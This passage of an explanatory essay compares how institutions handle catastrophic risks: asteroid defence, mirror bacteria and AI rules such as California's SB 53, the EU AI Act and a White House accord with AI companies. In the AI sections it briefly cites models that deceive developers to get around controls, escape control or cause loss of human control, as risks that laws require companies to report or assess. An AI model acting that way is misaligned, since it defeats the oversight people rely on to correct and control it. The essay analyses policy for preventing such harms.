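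The written thresholds meant that nobody had to decide under pressure whether a 1% risk was worth mentioning. Britain's internal plans for catastrophic risks have the same aim, but it is harder to define when an outbreak becomes a matter for the prime minister. Astronomers can also publish a rising risk without hiding their uncertainty, because anyone with the observations can check the calculation.

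Arrangements for acting on a warning are much less complete. In April 2024, American officials and foreign guests rehearsed the discovery of an imaginary asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years. According to NASA's summary of the exercise, the process for deciding on a space mission remained unclear in the United States and internationally.

### Why it worked without a disaster

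Asteroid defence had some precedents. In 1908 a mid-air explosion flattened a huge area of forest around Tunguska in Siberia. In July 1994 astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth, and members of Congress soon asked NASA how it would search for similar objects. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. The UN recommendations on a warning network came later that year, although experts had been working on them for much longer.

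So smaller and more distant events helped, as Sundaram and Mani would expect. But none of them killed many people, and Congress was already interested in the subject before the comet hit Jupiter. Four features of the hazard made action easy.

Astronomers can measure the risk of an asteroid impact, often decades ahead. NASA's task specifies an asteroid size, a percentage to find and a deadline, so auditors can see when the agency falls behind. The cost is modest, with the DART deflection test coming to about $325 million, or roughly a dollar per American. The work also has few opponents, because no industry profits from asteroid impacts.

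The lack of opponents might not last through a real emergency. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a technology able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. A deflection that only partly worked could move the impact from one country to another. Deflecting some large asteroids might require a nuclear explosion in space, which existing treaties forbid. States have agreed on how to look for asteroids but have not yet had to settle these harder questions.

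NASA was also well suited to asteroid defence because it already had astronomers and rocket engineers, and the work suited them. It gave the agency more reasons to build telescopes and spacecraft, whereas a health ministry that prepares for a catastrophic pandemic has to take money and staff from hospitals.

| Hazard | Measurable in advance? | One clear task? | Cost | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
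| Asteroid impact | Yes, often decades ahead | Find and deflect | Modest | Very few |
| Very large eruption | Partly, by monitoring volcanoes | For warnings, but not for food | Low for monitoring, high for food reserves | Few |
| Extreme solar storm | Only shortly beforehand | Protect transformers | Moderate | Grid companies that would have to pay |
| Severe pandemic | Only after the disease appears | No | High and permanent | People and businesses facing restrictions |
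| Nuclear war | No | No | Varies | Nuclear-armed states |

Very large eruptions are the closest match to asteroid impacts. An international office could monitor dangerous volcanoes, agree on common alert levels and publish a target, such as a minimum set of instruments on every volcano capable of a magnitude 7 eruption. None of this requires a disaster first, and hardly anybody would object. Governments may have done less about eruptions than about asteroids because a warning about an asteroid can lead to a mission to deflect it, whereas nobody can stop an eruption.

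Preparing for solar storms also involves a clear task, which is to protect the largest transformers or buy spares. But grid companies would be paying for protection that mostly benefits other people, so a specialist office would need the power to require it or the money to fund it. No single office could handle pandemics or nuclear war, because each requires many different kinds of work, which many people would resist.

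A specialist office can therefore handle the measurable part of a hazard well, but somebody still needs authority over everything else. If NASA predicted an impact but failed to prevent it, its office would have nothing to offer the survivors. The states and FEMA would be responsible for evacuation, shelter and food, and FEMA may not have written the annexes that are supposed to contain the plans.

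## Who is responsible when a new technology fits no existing agency?

When Congress wanted someone to look for asteroids, NASA already had the astronomers and rocket engineers. No agency was as obvious a choice for mirror life or artificial intelligence (AI). Sundaram and Mani include AI and other emerging technologies among the possible causes of an existential catastrophe, but neither AI nor mirror life has caused a disaster of that size. Unlike an asteroid, both are dangers that people would have to create, so somebody could have a duty not to create them.

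### What scientists fear about mirror life

Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Many molecules come in two forms that differ like a left and right hand. All known life builds DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would do the opposite. Nobody has made one, and evolution couldn't produce one step by step because too many molecules would have to change at once. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, RAND, 2026) suggests that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

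In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists warned against trying to create mirror bacteria. They explain that immune systems recognise microbes partly by how molecules fit together, as a glove fits a hand. A mirror bacterium's molecules would be the wrong way round, so the body might respond weakly or not at all. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying.

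The viruses and other microbes that prey on bacteria also depend on this fit, so mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubted that any treatment could stop the spread, because nobody could deliver drugs to whole forests and oceans.

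Most of the group had doubted the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, which makes their warning more credible. They also thought that not creating the bacteria would mean giving up few benefits, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without a living mirror cell.

### How strong is the evidence?

The case rests largely on reasoning from chemistry and on experiments with single molecules. Mirror proteins, for instance, resist being broken down in the body and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Nobody can safely test the whole claim, because that would require the organism itself.

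Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the evidence on immune systems is less certain than the evidence on antibiotics. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. But some researchers point out that the sugars immune systems use to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species. Immune systems may therefore cope better with reversed molecules than the warning implies.

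Food could also limit mirror bacteria, since many nutrients are left- or right-handed and the bacteria might not be able to use them. Adamala and colleagues accept this would be a handicap, but expect the bacteria to find enough nutrients that have no handedness.

Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, wants laboratories to test the immune question with mirror molecules alone. This seems the most useful next step, because the results could show that the risk is lower than feared without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror organism.

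If the biologists who argue that mirror life is dangerous are wrong, the main harm from following their advice is some lost research, whereas a mistake by the physicists who argued that the Large Hadron Collider was safe could have hidden a disaster.

How much research a ban would stop depends on where governments draw the line. A ban on creating a mirror organism would stop very little current work, since the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make one, but a ban on the steps that might lead to one would stop much more. Fady opposes making a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to build proteins, but others want one for manufacturing drugs. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) concede that these red lines "are not yet clear".

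### Who has taken a position?

Scientists had raised the danger in the journal *Science* as early as 1992. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted, among other things, "to design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European funders supported related work. The funders seem to have regarded a possible catastrophe mainly as an interesting scientific challenge. This is a better example than the British pandemic plans of what Sundaram and Mani suspect about how institutions recognise risks.

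Positions have changed quickly since the 2024 warning. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends setting international guardrails well before anyone can create a mirror organism. Ireland and Cuéllar and colleagues describe several other positions.

| Body | Position |
|---|---|
| Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety | Supported the main findings of the warning in 2025 |
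| Signatories at a 2025 biotechnology conference in Asilomar, California | Nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary worldwide moratorium |
| Several American research funders | No money for research aimed at creating mirror life |
| UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse |

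Some of this support comes from the same people. David Relman, who wrote with Cuéllar, and Matthew Nicotra, who contributed to RAND's guide, both signed the warning. The German committee's review counts for more because it was independent.

Britain's position is the weakest in the table because a funder can add a topic to its guidance without refusing to fund anything. The moratorium would be the strongest measure, but UNESCO's committee can only recommend it.

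### Which rules already apply to mirror life?

The clearest existing rule is in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which was issued on 20 July and prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The ban appears only in a footnote, as one example of research that makes a biological agent more dangerous.

The researcher must first decide whether the policy covers a proposal and sign a statement recording that decision. If the policy might apply, a committee at the researcher's institution helps assess the risks and benefits. A new independent board then advises the agency that would fund the work. The board may also audit up to 25% of the statements declaring that work isn't covered.

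Funding agencies enforce the policy, mainly by withdrawing money. They can bar a researcher or institution from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. This is a serious threat to a university, but it has little effect on a company or wealthy individual who doesn't seek federal grants. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks, and the government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop privately funded work.

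Scientists expect mirror bacteria to take a decade or more to create, but Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, an amount a large company could afford, might shorten that time.

The policy also doesn't require anyone to assess extreme outcomes. It covers research that could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which a bad influenza season might also cause. A low threshold is sensible for a ban, as in the Biological Weapons Convention, but it gives nobody a reason to work out what a mirror bacterium would do to harvests.

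The definitions also leave out experiments whose dangerous outcome experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". American reactor regulators used much the same reasoning to exclude Class 9 accidents. The policy bans outright any deliberate attempt to create a mirror organism, but its exclusion of unlikely outcomes could exempt an early step that makes the organism easier to build later, since any single step is unlikely to produce one.

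Microbiologists have objected that the policy as a whole is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, worried that officials could apply this policy too loosely or too strictly. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 were to stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. These are good reasons to consider mirror life separately, because a narrow ban on creating it would have far fewer opponents.

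Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that describes these disputes, reported in September that no government had banned mirror-life research by law. Other existing rules would help only partly:

- The Biological Weapons Convention allows peaceful work, so a laboratory could claim to be making drugs. Sundaram and Mani also note that nobody has tested what states would do about a violation.
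- American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA bind only those who receive federal grants, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*
- In August, the US National Institutes of Health proposed extending its laboratory safety rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards, but NIH (2026) issued this only as a draft for comment.

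### Why waiting for a small accident won't work

Governments usually regulate a technology after its first accidents. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that this approach would fail for mirror life, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They don't expect reliable early warnings either. If they are right, the smaller disaster, which is the only guide Sundaram and Mani identify, would never happen.

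Somebody has to watch for scientific milestones that signal a need for rules. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials think it is too early for rules but haven't decided what would show that the time had come. She wants "accountability around whose responsibility it is to look out for" these warning signs. No body has that job worldwide, though an American interagency group will do part of it by monitoring how AI affects biology.

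Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China on shared risk assessments and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. The promise makes sense because a mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as much as its enemy, though a government might find it hard to keep in a crisis. Kalra and colleagues also recommend starting on laws and treaties now, since both take years. Some of the scientists behind the original warning agree, and wrote in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint "is not enough".

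### California's law on AI

Companies already earn a great deal of money from AI. It has no obvious place on the UN's hazard list, although the American assessment of 2024 covered it. Lawmakers have put most of the duties on the companies that develop the most advanced models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it.

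The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. If 10% of humanity died, the death toll would be about 16 million times the law's threshold. A developer could comply by studying only an incident that kills a few hundred people.

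The low threshold has advantages, because an incident that kills 51 people is easier to imagine, test for and prove in court than a larger one. The list of dangers is more limiting. If a model helped a well-meaning laboratory create mirror bacteria for drug research, that assistance might not count as help with a weapon, however many people later died.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most reportable incidents involve harm, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The state can therefore collect reports of near misses, which planners for nuclear war and pandemics have often lacked. Large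 developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

The emergency office receives these reports but can't order a company to stop. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the full set of duties. The office is well placed to help after an incident in California, but it has no special expertise in judging whether a company's tests were good enough.

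### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the authorities more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act's timetable allows the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026 and gives developers of older models until August 2027 to comply.

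The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most powerful capabilities and could do widespread harm to, for example, public health or safety in the EU. It doesn't set a number of deaths. A code of practice that developers can sign specifies four such risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control could include extreme outcomes, so the Act comes closer than SB 53 to requiring companies to assess them. But a company can still decide how far to trace the consequences, and the Act covers harm in Europe.

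If the developer doesn't act, the Commission can. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to dangers. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Both laws use computing power to decide who is covered, because it is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do. But as training becomes more efficient, a developer can make an equally dangerous model with less computing power. The EU can designate a model below its threshold if its capabilities justify it. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the state's definitions, which the legislature would have to pass.

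### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also covers the meeting.

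| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team to keep watch on its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

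None of these commitments specifies a level of harm, so an auditor could check passwords and paperwork without asking whether a model might help someone start a pandemic. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The promised standards are also internal, which may leave each company to decide what its board committee will check.

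The pledges are voluntary, and the accord provides no penalty for breaking them. If a company broke one, the task force could complain publicly, and the government might use powers it has under other laws.

The AI task force is a new body run by people with other jobs. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission shares the lead. It adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and is also supposed to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

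The accord could still help, because outside auditors might find problems that a company's own staff missed, and Congress could later make the same arrangements compulsory. The three AI schemes and the American policy on mirror life give the first duty to similar people but differ greatly in who can intervene.

| Rule | Who assesses the risk first | Who can act if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| US policy on mirror life | The researcher | Funding agencies, by withdrawing money |
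| SB 53 | The developer | California's attorney general, in court |
| EU AI Act | The developer | The European Commission, with fines or withdrawal of the model |
| White House accord | The company, then an auditor it hires | Nobody, under the accord itself |

### Should developers have the first duty?

Developers know the most about what they are making. An AI company can test a model before anyone outside has seen it, and its engineers are likely to notice strange behaviour first. Delaying a release would also cost the company much less than dealing with the results would cost a government. If officials wrote detailed tests themselves, the tests would probably be out of date within months.

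Theories of duty also assign responsibility to developers, because developers both cause the risk and are able to reduce it. For example, some of the scientists who warned about mirror life had wanted to create it, understood what that would involve, and gave up the idea without being ordered to.

They had little money at stake, however. An AI company that finds a serious danger may lose billions of dollars if it delays a product while a competitor releases one, and most of the harm from releasing it would fall on other people. The company also chooses many of its own tests, and can stop testing when the results are reassuring. Even honest staff may come to believe what suits their employer. Tokyo Electric's engineers calculated the tsunami's height correctly enough, but their managers had reasons to wait.

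Scientists can have a conflict of interest too. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some may defend their own line of research even if it would make mirror bacteria easier to create. They want ethicists, industry and civil society to help decide the limits on such research.

The threat of lawsuits can't correct this for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. At $10 million a life, damages for 820 million deaths would come to $8.2 quadrillion, many times the annual output of the world economy. A disaster that kills thousands could therefore cost a company's shareholders as much as one that kills hundreds of millions.

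On balance, developers should have the first duty to investigate and report, but they shouldn't make the final decision on whether to proceed. An outside examiner needs access to the unreleased model, income the company doesn't control, and a public authority that must respond to its findings. Of the three AI schemes, only the EU's comes close to this, but the Commission's powers mainly concern models offered in Europe, and a dangerous model might do harm inside the company before it goes on sale.

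Mirror life needs a different second line of defence. Fines and audits work on organisations that expect to stay in business, but Kalra and colleagues point out that someone might build mirror bacteria as a weapon, or because they don't believe the warnings. A law against creating the organism, regardless of who funds the work, would at least let the police act before an experiment succeeded. But the police would first have to know about the experiment, and experts at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) were still asking which tools could detect mirror molecules or cells.
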